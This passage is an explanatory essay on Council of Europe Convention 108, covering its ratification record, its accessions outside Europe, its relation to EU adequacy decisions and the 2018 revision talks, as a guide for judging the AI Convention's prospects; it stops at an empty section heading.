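# Convention 108, the first binding data protection treaty, and what its record suggests for international AI agreements

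## What Convention 108 is and how a treaty becomes binding

Convention 108 was the first binding international treaty on personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened it for signature in Strasbourg on 28 January 1981. Its short name comes from its number in the European Treaty Series, and its formal title refers to protecting individuals when computers process their data. Fifty-five states now belong to it, eight of them outside Europe. The Council of Europe (2018) opened a revision, the 2018 protocol, for signature on 10 October 2018, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. In 2024 the Council opened a treaty on artificial intelligence, the AI Convention. Convention 108's 45-year record offers some guide to how many states may join the AI Convention and whether it may last.

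### The Council of Europe

Governments signed the Council of Europe's founding Statute in London on 5 May 1949, and it took effect that August, according to the organisation's treaty summaries. The Council is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and for the court in Strasbourg that rules on it. People often confuse it with the European Union, partly because the EU has an institution called the European Council, as the Council of Europe points out in its own guide. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, according to its *Member States*. The other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine.

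The EU can pass laws that bind all its members, sometimes even those that voted against them, and its Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes sure they comply. The Council of Europe instead drafts treaties, more than 200 of them by 2009, and each government decides whether to join each one. The Council's Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, adopts the final text by two thirds of the votes cast, which fixes the wording but does not bind any government.

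### From signature to entry into force: the United Kingdom

Once the Committee opens a treaty, a state usually begins by signing it, which announces that it intends to join. According to the Council of Europe's treaty glossary, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification binds the state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal document of consent, usually after parliament has approved the treaty, and the state deposits the document with the organisation's Secretary General. Most states send it by post, according to the Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009). A state that has signed may ratify at any time or not at all.

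The United Kingdom signed Convention 108 on 14 May 1981. It could not ratify immediately, because Article 4 requires each state to have a data protection law in place by the day the Convention takes effect there, and Britain had none. The government set out its plans in a White Paper in April 1982 and published a Bill that December. The 1983 general election interrupted the Bill's passage, so ministers had to start again with a second Bill.

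Leon Brittan, the Home Secretary, gave the House of Commons two reasons for ratifying, according to *Data Protection Bill*, Hansard's official report of the debate. Ratification would reassure people about computer records, and it would admit Britain to "what one might call the European data protection club", so that British firms would not be at a disadvantage against firms elsewhere in Europe. Brittan had reason to stress trade when trying to win over a business-minded party, but the mover of the first Bill in the House of Lords had made the same case in stronger terms, arguing that countries with data protection laws would restrict the flow of data to countries without them and that Britain's young computer industry would suffer (Hansard, 1983).

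Parliament passed the Act in 1984. The government deposited its ratification on 26 August 1987, more than six years after signing the Convention. The Convention takes effect for a new party on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the deposit. That period ended on 26 November, so the Convention bound the United Kingdom from 1 December 1987.

Other states ratified anywhere from the day they signed to decades later. The Dutch government's treaty database gives the dates for every party in Overheid.nl's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*. Switzerland and Azerbaijan signed and ratified on the same day. Türkiye signed on the opening day in 1981 and ratified in May 2016. Among the 46 states that ratified when they signed or afterwards, the median gap was about two and a half years, and seven took more than ten. The number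 of signatures can therefore far exceed the number of states the treaty binds.

A state can also join a treaty by accession, which takes one step, without signing first, and has the same legal effect as ratification. States outside the Council of Europe join Convention 108 this way, and they need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers and the unanimous vote of the convention's parties that sit on that committee. Under provisional application, a state declares that it will apply a treaty before the treaty enters into force. The 1981 text has no clause on this, but the 2018 protocol does.

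### Computer files and the first data laws

In the 1960s and 1970s governments and companies moved payrolls, social security records and medical files onto computers. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) describes this change. The committee that drafted Convention 108 wrote the report as a commentary, published alongside the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Computer files held far more than paper ones, and their owners could search and combine them quickly. Existing laws on secrecy or confidentiality covered parts of the problem, but few gave people any control over what others stored about them. Censuses around 1970 also caused alarm, both because of the questions they included and because computers were used to process the answers.

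The German state of Hesse passed a data protection act in October 1970. Sweden passed a national law in May 1973 that required official permission to keep a computerised file on individuals. *The Data Act 1973* (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1996) gives an English text. By the end of the decade, seven Council of Europe members had general data protection laws, and Portugal, Spain and Austria had written data protection into their constitutions.

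In 1968 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, asked whether the European Convention on Human Rights and national laws protected privacy against modern technology. A study found that national laws did not. The Committee of Ministers responded, before there was a data protection treaty, with two non-binding resolutions, one in 1973 for the private sector and one in 1974 for the public sector. Later national laws largely matched them.

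National laws generally did not apply abroad, so a company could easily avoid them by moving its files to a "data haven", a country with weak rules or none. Some states responded by requiring export licences for personal data, which threatened the routine data traffic of banks, airlines and credit card companies. The experts considered a treaty based on reciprocity, under which each country would refuse to process data about another country's residents in ways that the other country's law forbade. They rejected this because it was impractical and would have given people different rights depending on where they lived. Instead, they chose a set of principles common to all parties. Work on the text began in 1976, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 September 1980.

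### The OECD guidelines of 1980

Six days later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted guidelines on the same subject. Its members were mostly rich market economies, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. An expert group led by the Australian judge Michael Kirby wrote the guidelines. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) contains eight principles, among them limits on collection, a stated purpose for collecting data, security safeguards and the individual's right to see and challenge data about them. Members revised the document in 2013 but kept the eight principles.

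The resemblance to Convention 108 was deliberate. The two drafting groups kept in close contact, and the four non-European countries just named each sent an observer to the Council of Europe's committee. Kirby's group explained the differences in a memorandum that the OECD (2001) later reprinted. The guidelines have no legal force, whereas the Convention binds the states that ratify it, so the Council of Europe's drafters had dealt with exceptions in more detail. The guidelines also cover any handling of personal data that endangers privacy, by whatever method, while the Convention deals mainly with automatic processing. Some OECD members had stressed the advantages of a binding treaty, and the group left that option open for later.

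### The 1981 text

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) has 27 short articles and covers both public and private bodies. Its central duties fall on the "controller of the file", the person or body that decides what a set of data is for and what goes into it.

Article 5 requires controllers to obtain and process personal data fairly and lawfully. They must store the data for specified and legitimate purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The data must be accurate, relevant and no more extensive than the purpose requires, and controllers may keep them in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Article 6 prohibits automated processing of data on racial origin, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life or criminal convictions unless national law provides suitable safeguards. Article 7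 requires security measures against loss, unauthorised access and alteration.

Under Article 8, anyone may find out that a file exists, what it is for and who controls it. People may ask whether a file holds data about them and obtain a copy in a form they can understand, without excessive delay or cost. If the processing broke the rules, they may have the data corrected or erased, and they must have a remedy if the controller ignores their requests.

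Article 9 limits these rights by letting a state depart from Articles 5, 6 and 8 where its law provides for the exception and the exception is necessary in a democratic society, for instance to protect state security, public safety or tax collection, or to fight crime. The drafters took this formula from the European Convention on Human Rights. They wrote that, as under that convention, what counts as necessary cannot be fixed for all countries and all times.

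In return for the common standard, Article 12 bars a party from prohibiting transfers of personal data to another party, or requiring authorisation for them, solely to protect privacy. A party may still restrict special categories of data that its own law singles out, unless the receiving state protects them equally well. It may also block transfers that would pass through another party to a country outside the treaty. Freer movement of data between parties was the commercial half of the bargain that Brittan had in mind.

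### What the Convention left to national law

Individuals cannot sue on Convention 108 directly. It requires states to legislate and gives them wide discretion in how they do so. A government may use statutes, regulations or administrative rules, but a voluntary industry code on its own is not enough. It can choose civil, administrative or criminal penalties. It must name an authority to deal with requests from other parties, but the 1981 text does not oblige it to create a data protection regulator. The drafters also thought it too early to settle which country's law applies when processing spans several countries.

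Britain met Article 8 by making computer users enter their files in a public register. Elsewhere a controller only had to give its name to anyone who asked. Ireland took a more literal approach, and the Irish Statute Book's *Data Protection Act, 1988* (1988) includes the whole Convention as its first schedule.

States could also narrow their obligations. Article 25 forbids reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from parts of a treaty, but Article 3 lets a state declare that it will exclude categories of files that its own data protection law does not already cover. When Ireland ratified in 1990, it excluded files that ministers considered necessary for state security.

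### The first five ratifications

Convention 108 needed five ratifications by Council of Europe members to enter into force. The drafters said they chose the number because they wanted wide geographic scope, though five was less than a quarter of the 21 members at the time. The low figure made an early start possible, but the Convention still took more than four years to enter into force. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention for the protection of individuals with regard to automatic processing* (1988) lists the deposits: Sweden on 29 September 1982, France on 24 March 1983, Spain on 31 January 1984, Norway on 20 February 1984 and West Germany on 19 June 1985. After a three-month wait, the Convention entered into force on 1 October 1985, three years after Sweden had ratified it.

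All five had legislated or written data protection into their constitutions before 1981. Britain, which had done neither, came sixth.

### Uptake and durability

Uptake means how many states become bound by a treaty, which ones, and how fast. The following totals for Convention 108 are based on dates from Overheid.nl and include Montenegro, which inherited its membership when it became independent in 2006.

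| End of year | States that had ratified, acceded or succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 5 |
| 1990 | 10 |
| 1995 | 17 |
| 2000 | 21 |
| 2005 | 35 |
| 2010 | 43 |
| 2015 | 47 |
| 2019 | 55 |

In 1990, nine years after the Convention opened for signature, only ten states had joined, all in western Europe, and there was little sign that more would. The busiest five years were 2001 to 2005, when 14 states joined, most of them former communist countries. At least for this treaty, early totals are a weak guide to final ones. Totals also don't show why states joined. A state may ratify because it values privacy, wants the trade, or belongs to or deals with another organisation that expects it to.

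Durability is harder to measure because it has several parts. One is whether members stay. Article 26 lets any party leave on about six months' notice, so the official record would show the date of any departure. Another is whether states obey, which depends on court rulings, inspections and the quality of national laws. No single register tracks this. The last is whether the text still applies as technology changes. The drafters in 1981 were thinking of punched cards and magnetic tape, but they expected the machines to change and deliberately defined automatic processing broadly. Rulings that apply the 1981 text to new systems show whether that worked.

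The evidence on both questions varies in strength. Ratification dates are the firmest evidence, but they do not show why states ratified. Negotiating papers record what governments asked for and conceded, and treaty texts and court rulings show which obligations resulted. Comparative studies of many treaties can indicate whether Convention 108 is typical. The AI Convention's first years provide the most direct evidence on AI agreements, but that record is also the shortest.

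## How the Convention spread beyond Europe

Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty, had been open for 32 years before a state outside Europe joined it. Uruguay deposited its accession on 10 April 2013, and seven more states in Africa and Latin America followed over the next six years. Morocco was the last to join, on 28 May 2019. In July 2026, the Dutch government's list of parties showed no newcomers since.

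### Slow in Europe, late elsewhere

Long gaps between signing and ratifying were common inside Europe too. Italy signed in February 1983 and ratified in March 1997. Greece took 12 years, Cyprus more than 15, and Türkiye took the longest, at 35. When Türkiye ratified in May 2016, every member of the Council of Europe had become a party, so further growth had to come from outside the organisation.

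The table lists the eight non-European parties. The Council of Europe's *Parties* page lists an expert opinion on each state's request to join, and the second column gives the year in that opinion's reference number. The last column shows whether the European Commission had found the country's data protection adequate by July 2026.

| State | Opinion on its request | Accession | EU adequacy decision |
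|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2011 | 10 April 2013 | 2012 |
| Mauritius | 2014 | 17 June 2016 | None |
| Senegal | 2015 | 25 August 2016 | None |
| Tunisia | 2015 | 18 July 2017 | None |
| Cabo Verde | 2016 | 19 June 2018 | None |
| Mexico | 2017 | 28 June 2018 | None |
| Argentina | 2017 | 25 February 2019 | 2003 |
| Morocco | 2012 | 28 May 2019 | None |

Seven of the eight joined within about two years of receiving their opinion, and Morocco took about seven years. Comparing these times with the longer ones for Italy or Greece overstates the newcomers' speed, because a European state could sign first and legislate later, whereas these states generally had a data protection law before they applied.

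Four of the eight joined between June 2018 and May 2019. Around that time New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner called the Convention a "slow burner" but noted that the pace had picked up. No other state from outside Europe has joined since. The latest request on the Council's list of opinions is Mexico's, from 2017. Of the nine states on that list, only Burkina Faso has not joined.

Since then, Costa Rica has come closest to acceding. An expert report evaluated it for accession in 2020, and the Convention's committee was still discussing the case in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee admitted Kazakhstan as an observer and heard from two existing observers, Brazil and the Philippines, but the report records no new invitation to accede. Declared intentions have not reliably led to accession either. Ghana's vice president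 said that his country was preparing to accede, according to Ghana Business News' *Ghana preparing to accede to Convention 108+ on Data Protection*, but Ghana was not among the parties in July 2026.

### Article 23 and the missing word "European"

From the start, the drafters wanted countries outside Europe to join. Their 1981 explanatory report gives this as the reason the title omits the word "European". They wrote Article 23, on accession by non-members, mainly with the non-European OECD countries in mind. Of these countries, four sent observers to the drafting committee, and none of the four has joined.

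Article 23 lets the Committee of Ministers invite a non-member state to join the Convention by a two-thirds vote, provided every party with a seat on the committee agrees. Since all 46 member states are now parties, any one of them can block an invitation. The eight non-European parties have no seat and therefore no vote, though the Council's secretariat consults them.

The Council of Europe set out the procedure in a Treaty Office guide from July 2022. The ministers can in principle invite a state unprompted, but by custom the state's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on instructions, first writes to the Secretary General. The secretariat then consults all the Council's members and the non-member parties, and asks the Convention's consultative committee of experts for an opinion on the candidate's law. A group of government representatives who deal with legal cooperation examines the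 request, and the ministers' deputies usually decide.

The expert committee's role in accessions developed through practice, since the 1981 text gives it no such role. In 2008 the committee recommended that the ministers invite non-members whose laws met the Convention's standard to join, and the ministers agreed to examine requests in light of that recommendation. Uruguay made the first request from outside Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Secretariat Comments on the strengthening of the Convention's follow-up mechanism* (2011).

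An invitation is valid for five years under a rule the ministers adopted in April 2013. In that time the state has to bring its law into line with the Convention and complete its own procedures for joining. A representative then normally deposits the instrument of accession with the Secretary General or the deputy in Strasbourg and signs a record of the deposit. The Convention takes effect after the same three-month wait as for European states. A new member must also accept the 2018 protocol and, since April 2022, contribute to the cost of monitoring.

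### Burkina Faso's unfinished accession

Burkina Faso went through most of these steps without becoming a party. Marguerite Ouedraogo, who headed the country's data protection authority, describes the process in *Processus d'adhésion du Burkina Faso à la Convention 108* (2018). By her account, most of the pressure to join came from the authority.

In October 2013 the Council of Europe invited Burkina Faso to observe the talks on modernising the Convention. For the 2016 talks, the country's data protection authority included the head of the foreign ministry's treaty department in its delegation, so that the government would take more interest in joining. The authority then asked the foreign minister to start the procedure for joining. The embassy in Paris passed on the request, which the Secretary General received on 17 November 2016.

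The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Request for Accession by Burkina Faso* (2017) compared the country's 2004 data protection law with the Convention article by article. It found that the law exempted data processed for individual medical treatment, did not state that personal data must be accurate, and left sexual life off its list of sensitive data. The rules on sending data abroad also needed improvement. The opinion nevertheless concluded that the law "generally satisfies" the Convention and recommended inviting Burkina Faso to join.

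The opinion dealt almost entirely with the law as written. It covered practice only in a short table of the national authority's work, which included 40 formal complaints.

About four months after the letter arrived, the ministers agreed to the request at their meeting of 22 and 23 March 2017, as the Council of Europe's *Congratulations Burkina Faso for being invited to accede to Convention 108* (2017) announced. Burkina Faso redrafted its law to fit the Convention, and in 2018 the bill was awaiting approval by the cabinet and then parliament. Under the five-year rule the invitation would have lapsed in March 2022.

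The case shows that the Council of Europe did not set a very high bar for applicants at this stage. It also acted quickly, and the delay occurred in the applicant country. Ouedraogo's slides show how a regulator can bring a treaty to a government's attention, though regulators have an obvious interest in treaties that strengthen their position.

### Schengen, Europol and EU membership

Dates can rule out some explanations of why states joined and support others. If a state received a benefit before it joined, joining was not a condition of receiving it. If several states ratified shortly before a deadline that called for data protection, the deadline is a likely cause, although something else in the same years may explain the timing. Dates do not show what ministers wanted or how they ranked their reasons.

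Police cooperation gave some western European governments a reason to adopt data protection rules quickly. In 1990 Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the convention implementing the Schengen agreement, which provided for ending checks at their common borders and creating a shared police database. Article 117 required each state to protect personal data in that database at least to the standard set by the principles of Convention 108, and no state could receive data until its rules were in force. The 1995 convention that established Europol, the EU's police agency, set the same minimum in Article 14.

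Both provisions required states to meet the Convention's standard but not to ratify it. Even so, the dates of ratification are consistent with the provisions having encouraged it. France, Germany and Luxembourg were already parties in 1990. Belgium ratified in May 1993 and the Netherlands in August. Portugal, which had joined the Schengen group in 1991, followed in September. The group lifted its border checks in March 1995. Italy, the last of the EU's fifteen members to ratify, did so in March 1997, seven months before Schengen checks began to end there and about eighteen months before the Europol convention took effect.

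EU data protection law makes this evidence harder to interpret. A 1995 directive required every member state to legislate by October 1998, and its preamble described the aim as giving substance to the principles in Convention 108 and amplifying them. A government that had to pass such a law anyway could ratify the Convention with little extra work. Italy's ratification could be explained by either Schengen or the directive, and probably owed something to both. Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal ratified before the directive, so Schengen better explains their decisions.

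Prospective EU membership may well explain the rush of ratifications from 2001 to 2005. All ten states that joined the EU in May 2004 had already ratified Convention 108, seven of them between May 2001 and February 2003. Romania and Bulgaria ratified in 2002 and joined in 2007, and Croatia ratified in 2005 and joined in 2013. Candidates had to adopt EU law, including the 1995 directive, so they needed data protection laws whatever they thought of the Convention.

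Russia, Azerbaijan and Monaco ratified Convention 108 without being candidates for EU membership, while Türkiye became a candidate in 1999 but did not ratify until 2016. The prospect of visa-free travel to the EU seems to have persuaded it. In 2013 the EU set conditions for lifting the visa requirement for Turkish citizens, and its roadmap listed Convention 108 among the treaties Türkiye should ratify. The Turkish parliament passed the country's first general data protection law in March 2016, and the government ratified the Convention within six weeks.

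### Adequacy as an incentive

The EU could offer countries such as Uruguay and Senegal, which could not become members, easier access to European data. Once the Commission adopts an adequacy decision, companies and public bodies can send personal data from the EU to the country concerned without further safeguards. Under Recital 105 of the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, the Commission should take a country's accession to Convention 108 into account when it assesses adequacy.

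The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)451* (2018) describes accession to the Convention as "a useful preparation" for an adequacy finding in a number of countries, which it does not name. The Commission was then asking governments to approve ratification of the 2018 protocol, so it had reason to present the Convention in a good light.

Argentina does not fit this account. The Commission recognised its law as adequate in 2003, almost sixteen years before the country joined the Convention in 2019, so Argentina did not join to obtain that decision.

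Uruguay's case is closer, because the two procedures overlapped. Uruguay asked the Commission for an adequacy decision in October 2008, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Finds Uruguay Data Protection Law Provides Adequate Safeguards*. The EU's national data protection regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2010. The Council of Europe's ministers invited Uruguay to accede in July 2011, and the Commission adopted its decision in August 2012. Uruguay completed its accession in April 2013.

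The Commission's decision cited the Council of Europe invitation and Uruguay's acceptance of the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The prospect of joining the Convention may therefore have strengthened Uruguay's case, but the Commission made its decision before Uruguay joined.

The other six joined the Convention without adequacy, and none had gained it by July 2026. The European Commission's *Report on the first review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* (2024) lists the eleven countries and territories that gained adequacy under the old directive and kept it. Argentina and Uruguay are the only non-European parties among them. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page adds Japan in 2019, the United Kingdom and South Korea in 2021, the United States in 2023 for companies that join a special framework, and Brazil in January 2026. Mexico and the five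 African parties appear on neither list.

No state outside Europe has joined Convention 108 first and then received an EU adequacy decision. Seven have received one without joining: Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Brazil. Even within Europe, the Commission has not always required the Convention to apply. When Denmark ratified in 1989, it declared that the Convention would not apply to the Faroe Islands, yet the Commission recognised the islands as adequate.

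Brazil is the most informative case because its adequacy decision is the newest and was made under the GDPR, with recital 105 in force. The Commission's draft decision relied on Brazil's constitution, its 2018 data protection law, its national regulator and its membership of the American Convention on Human Rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission launched procedure on adequacy decision for personal data transfers* (2025). Kanstinger's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (2026) reports that the two sides then recognised each other's rules on 26 and 27 January 2026. The American Convention evidently served as the proof of international commitment that Convention 108 might otherwise have provided.

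Some governments may still have joined because of adequacy. Those without an adequacy decision may have hoped, even if wrongly, that joining would help them get one. Those that already had one may have joined to help keep it, since the Commission has to review its decisions periodically. But as of 2026, there is little sign that accession speeds up an adequacy decision.

The Convention promises free data flows among its members, but EU law sets its own conditions for transfers to countries outside the EU. A Mexican company therefore cannot rely on its country's membership to receive data from Germany. The Commission acknowledged this mismatch in 2018 and noted that the protocol would write an exception for groups of states such as the EU into the Convention. Leon Brittan's trade argument to the House of Commons is weaker for newer members such as Mexico than it was for Britain in the 1980s.

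### Laws that already fitted, and help from Strasbourg

A more modest explanation is that some countries had laws close enough to the Convention to make joining easy. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has tracked privacy laws worldwide, examined 33 of the 39 national laws that then existed outside Europe. According to his abstract, which barnoldlaw (2012) reproduced, he looked for features that the EU directive and Convention 108 required but the OECD guidelines and a similar framework for Asia-Pacific economies did not. He found far more European influence than observers had realised, and it was growing.

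The expert committee found that Argentina's law fully complied with the Convention, according to the law firm Marval's *Argentina Invited to Accede to Convention 108*. The ministers invited Argentina to accede in September 2017. It was the eighth non-member to receive an invitation, according to the Council of Europe's *Congratulations to the Republic of Argentina for being invited to accede* (2017).

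A suitable law allowed a country to join the Convention, but many countries with one did not. Greenleaf counted 137 countries with data privacy laws by November 2019, at least 80 more than the Convention had parties. A few of these, such as Hong Kong, could not join because they are not states. Most of the others could have applied, but the Council's list shows only nine that got as far as an opinion.

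French-style institutions may help explain the African accessions. Burkina Faso's data protection authority has almost the same name as France's, the national commission on information technology and freedoms, and French-speaking regulators meet each year through their own association. All five African parties belong to the international organisation of French-speaking countries. Shared legal traditions and regular contact would make a Council of Europe treaty familiar to officials in Senegal or Tunisia, but this is an inference from the pattern, and governments may have had other reasons for joining.

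The Council of Europe also recruited countries outside Europe. On 17 June 2016 it held a conference in Strasbourg on taking the Convention beyond Europe (Greenleaf 2016, *Renewing Convention 108*), and Mauritius deposited its accession the same day.

Training and advice continue after a state joins. In June 2026 Senegal's regulator told the Convention's committee that it had run a course with Interpol in Dakar that April on how police handle biometric data. The Council also helps non-members. At the same meeting the committee offered support to Kazakhstan, which had just become an observer, and Burkina Faso took part in the modernisation talks for three years before it applied. This contact makes an application more likely, because officials learn the procedure and get to know the people who run it. But it gives a government little reason to complete the process, since much of the help comes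 either way.

### Greenleaf's test for Asia

Asia is the obvious place to look for growth, but no Asian state outside the Council of Europe has joined. *The prospects for Asian accessions to data protection Convention 108+* (Greenleaf, 2019) examined 25 jurisdictions and found ten that might one day accede. *How far can Convention 108+ 'globalise'* (Greenleaf, 2020) turned the method into a sequence of seven possible obstacles: the jurisdiction is not a state, it is not a democracy, its law covers too little, it has no independent regulator, the law's substance is not good enough, it has only a draft law, or it has neither a law nor a draft.

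Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau do not meet the first condition, statehood, because the United Nations does not treat Taiwan as a state and China would have to join on behalf of the other two. China and Vietnam do not meet Greenleaf's second condition, democracy. The treaty does not list this condition. Greenleaf inferred it from the requirement that exceptions be necessary in a democratic society and from the committee's plans for evaluating candidates. That inference is open to argument, because the experts' opinion on Burkina Faso, given under the 1981 text, did not assess the country's democratic institutions.

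Convention 108+ requires laws that cover government as well as business, which ruled out several more countries. In 2019 the laws of Singapore, Malaysia, India and Indonesia covered only business. Another common problem was that regulators were not independent. In Singapore and Malaysia the government could give the regulator instructions, and in Bhutan and Nepal a ministry enforced the law.

Greenleaf checked the laws that passed these tests for twenty features that go beyond the basic privacy principles. Ten were typical of European law after 1995, and ten were newer ones common to the GDPR and Convention 108+. The average law across 14 Asian jurisdictions had about six of the older features and two of the newer ones. Thailand had 13 of the twenty, South Korea at least 12 and the Philippines seven. He judged that only South Korea and Thailand could hope to join with modest amendments, and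 neither had said it wanted to.

Greenleaf also contrasted Asia with Europe, where governments share courts, parliaments and permanent officials who press them towards common rules. Asia has no regional court or legislature, and its privacy regulators meet only in informal groups. Only five of the 25 jurisdictions let individuals take complaints about civil and political rights to the United Nations. Each Asian government would have to decide on its own that the Convention was worth joining.

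His study measured whether countries could join, and he added "if they wish to". Later events suggest that willingness matters more. In January 2020 South Korea passed the bills he was waiting for, and the Commission granted it adequacy in December 2021, but it has not joined the Convention. Nor have Indonesia and Sri Lanka, which passed general data protection laws in 2022.

Greenleaf found it unclear which provisions of Convention 108+ a candidate must meet in full. The Convention and the committee's guidelines gave little help, although past practice had been flexible. He recommended making that flexibility more transparent. A government unsure whether its law would pass has some reason not to apply, especially when failure would be public. The newer standard is also higher, by his estimate roughly midway between the 1981 text and the GDPR. In 2018 the Commission expected the revision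 to make accession more attractive, but the eight non-European states that have joined had all been invited before the protocol opened for signature.

### The large states outside

Mexico and Argentina are the largest economies among the eight non-European countries that have joined. The biggest economies outside Europe have all stayed out, and the reasons are much better documented for some than for others.

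China faces the highest legal barriers to joining. In 2019 Greenleaf listed its lack of democracy, an independent regulator and a law covering the public sector. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 now covers state bodies, but its lead enforcer, the Cyberspace Administration, is a government agency and far from the complete independence that Convention 108+ requires.

In Greenleaf's view, India's data protection law in 2019 had no regulator and little substance, and the EU had twice declined to recognise the country's protections as adequate. A new act, passed in 2023, creates a Data Protection Board, but the central government appoints its members and can exempt state agencies from the act. Both powers would be hard to reconcile with Convention 108+, which does not allow wholesale exemptions of this kind.

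Japan's absence is harder to explain. The country helped shape the 1981 text as an observer and was still an observer in 2018. In 2019 its independent regulator supervised only the private sector, which Greenleaf counted as an obstacle to joining. A 2021 reform brought public bodies under the same regulator, which removes most of the problem, but Japan has not applied to join. Membership would add little for its companies because the EU has recognized Japan's private-sector data protection as adequate since 2019.

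Brazil sent a representative to the committee's June 2026 meeting and has a general law, a national regulator, and now an EU adequacy decision. It looks at least as well qualified for membership as Argentina or Mexico. Neither the Commission's reasoning nor the committee's report explains why it remains an observer. The simplest guess is that adequacy was what it most wanted from Europe.

The United States does not appear to have published a reason for staying out, but there is a clear legal obstacle. Convention 108+ calls for rules across business and government and an independent authority to enforce them, while the United States has long had separate federal privacy laws for matters such as medical records and credit reports. Congress would have to pass a general privacy law before the country could join. American companies can meanwhile receive European data under the 2023 framework,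 which replaced two earlier arrangements that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down. The United States has ratified the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has spread more widely outside Europe. Its distance from Europe therefore does not explain its absence from Convention 108.

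## The negotiation of the 2018 revision

Governments spent seven and a half years rewriting Convention 108, while the Council of Europe was recruiting members outside Europe. Experts finished a full draft after two years, and government delegates approved most of it in December 2014, but adoption took another three and a half years. The European Union was still writing its own data protection law, and governments disagreed over a few clauses, with Russia the most persistent objector.

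### From Istanbul to Elsinore

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24–26 November 2010 | Justice ministers meeting in Istanbul adopt a resolution on data protection and privacy |
| 21 June 2011 | The Consultative Committee's bureau reports on a public consultation |
| January 2012 | The European Commission proposes the GDPR |
| 27–30 November 2012 | The Consultative Committee adopts its draft |
| 12–14 November 2013 | Government delegates meet for the first time, as CAHDATA |
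| 1–3 December 2014 | CAHDATA approves a text, with reservations |
| 27 April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR |
| 15–16 June 2016 | CAHDATA holds its last meeting |
| 24 November 2017 | The Parliamentary Assembly gives Opinion 296 on the draft |
| 18 May 2018 | Ministers adopt the protocol at Elsinore in Denmark |
| 10 October 2018 | The protocol opens for signature |

The first document cited in the preamble to the Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) is the Istanbul resolution. After the resolution, the Convention's Consultative Committee consulted the public, and its bureau presented the results in the Council of Europe's *Report on the consultation on the modernisation of Convention 108* (2011). According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018), there was broad agreement that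 the treaty should keep its general, technology-neutral wording, remain open to countries worldwide, and be compatible with other legal frameworks. The commitment to compatibility later gave the EU much of its leverage.

The Committee of Ministers passed the experts' draft to CAHDATA, an ad hoc committee in which every member government could have a seat. In April 2014 CAHDATA planned its "third and last" meeting for that December, according to the Council of Europe (2014). The delegates approved a text there and asked the secretariat to send it to the ministers for adoption. But the Commission and Russia had attached reservations in footnotes, and the ministers did not adopt the text. They reconvened CAHDATA once the EU's law was complete. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2016) shows that officials expected to meet on 18 and 19 May, but they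 met four weeks later.

The draft then stayed with the ministers and their deputies for 23 months. The Assembly's opinion was advisory, and the ministers "took note" of it when they adopted the protocol, according to the Council of Europe's *Decision of the Committee of Ministers* (2018). They planned to open the protocol for signature on 25 June 2018, during a session of the Assembly, but later postponed the opening to 10 October. A footnote to the decision gives the new date but no reason for the change.

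### Delegations and the public record

CAHDATA's reports list everyone who attended, and in June 2016 there were 105 participants. Most governments sent one or two people, usually from a ministry or a data protection regulator. Russia sent seven, including two experts from its Federal Security Service, and Azerbaijan's delegate also came from a security service, according to the Council of Europe.

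Uruguay was the only non-European party at the time and the only non-European state with a member's seat. Japan, Mexico, Morocco, the United States and South Korea's privacy regulator also attended in December 2014. By June 2016, Senegal, Ghana, Cabo Verde and an Indonesian law professor had joined, and the Americans and South Koreans were no longer listed. Neither report records a reservation by any non-European participant. The reports contain little beyond agreed wording and formal objections, so these participants may have been content or may have raised concerns informally.

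EU governments' positions are known mainly from papers that the EU kept restricted until autumn 2019. The Council of the European Union's *Negotiations on the modernisation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2014) contains a table of comments from February 2014. An updated version from that April, also released by the Council, adds objections from individual member states. The equivalent paper for the June 2016 meeting was also marked restricted when it reached Vienna, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Negotiations on the modernisation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2016).

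The official history gives the least detail on the final stage. The 2018 explanatory report says that CAHDATA "finalised its proposals" in June 2016, then goes straight to adoption without mentioning Russia's objections. In August 2016 the Russian delegation stated that the articles on exceptions, transfers and voting "remain unresolved to date", according to a footnote in the Council of Europe's *Draft Explanatory Report*. Comparing the June 2016 wording with the final text shows what later changed, but not who asked for each change.

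Participants' accounts fill some of these gaps. Graham Greenleaf attended the June 2016 meeting as an observer for the Australian Privacy Foundation. His article *Renewing Convention 108* called the revision "GDPR Lite" and linked both it and the recruitment drive outside Europe to the completion of the GDPR. The foundation's 2014 letter to the Consultative Committee's chair, *Convention 108*, noted that Europe's data protection authorities had endorsed the modernisation work that June. The June 2016 list supports Marguerite Ouedraogo's account of how her authority drew Burkina Faso's foreign ministry into the talks, since it includes a foreign affairs adviser in her delegation of four. These participants wanted the Convention to spread, and their accounts reveal little about the bargaining between Russia and the EU.

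### What the GDPR delayed and what it supplied

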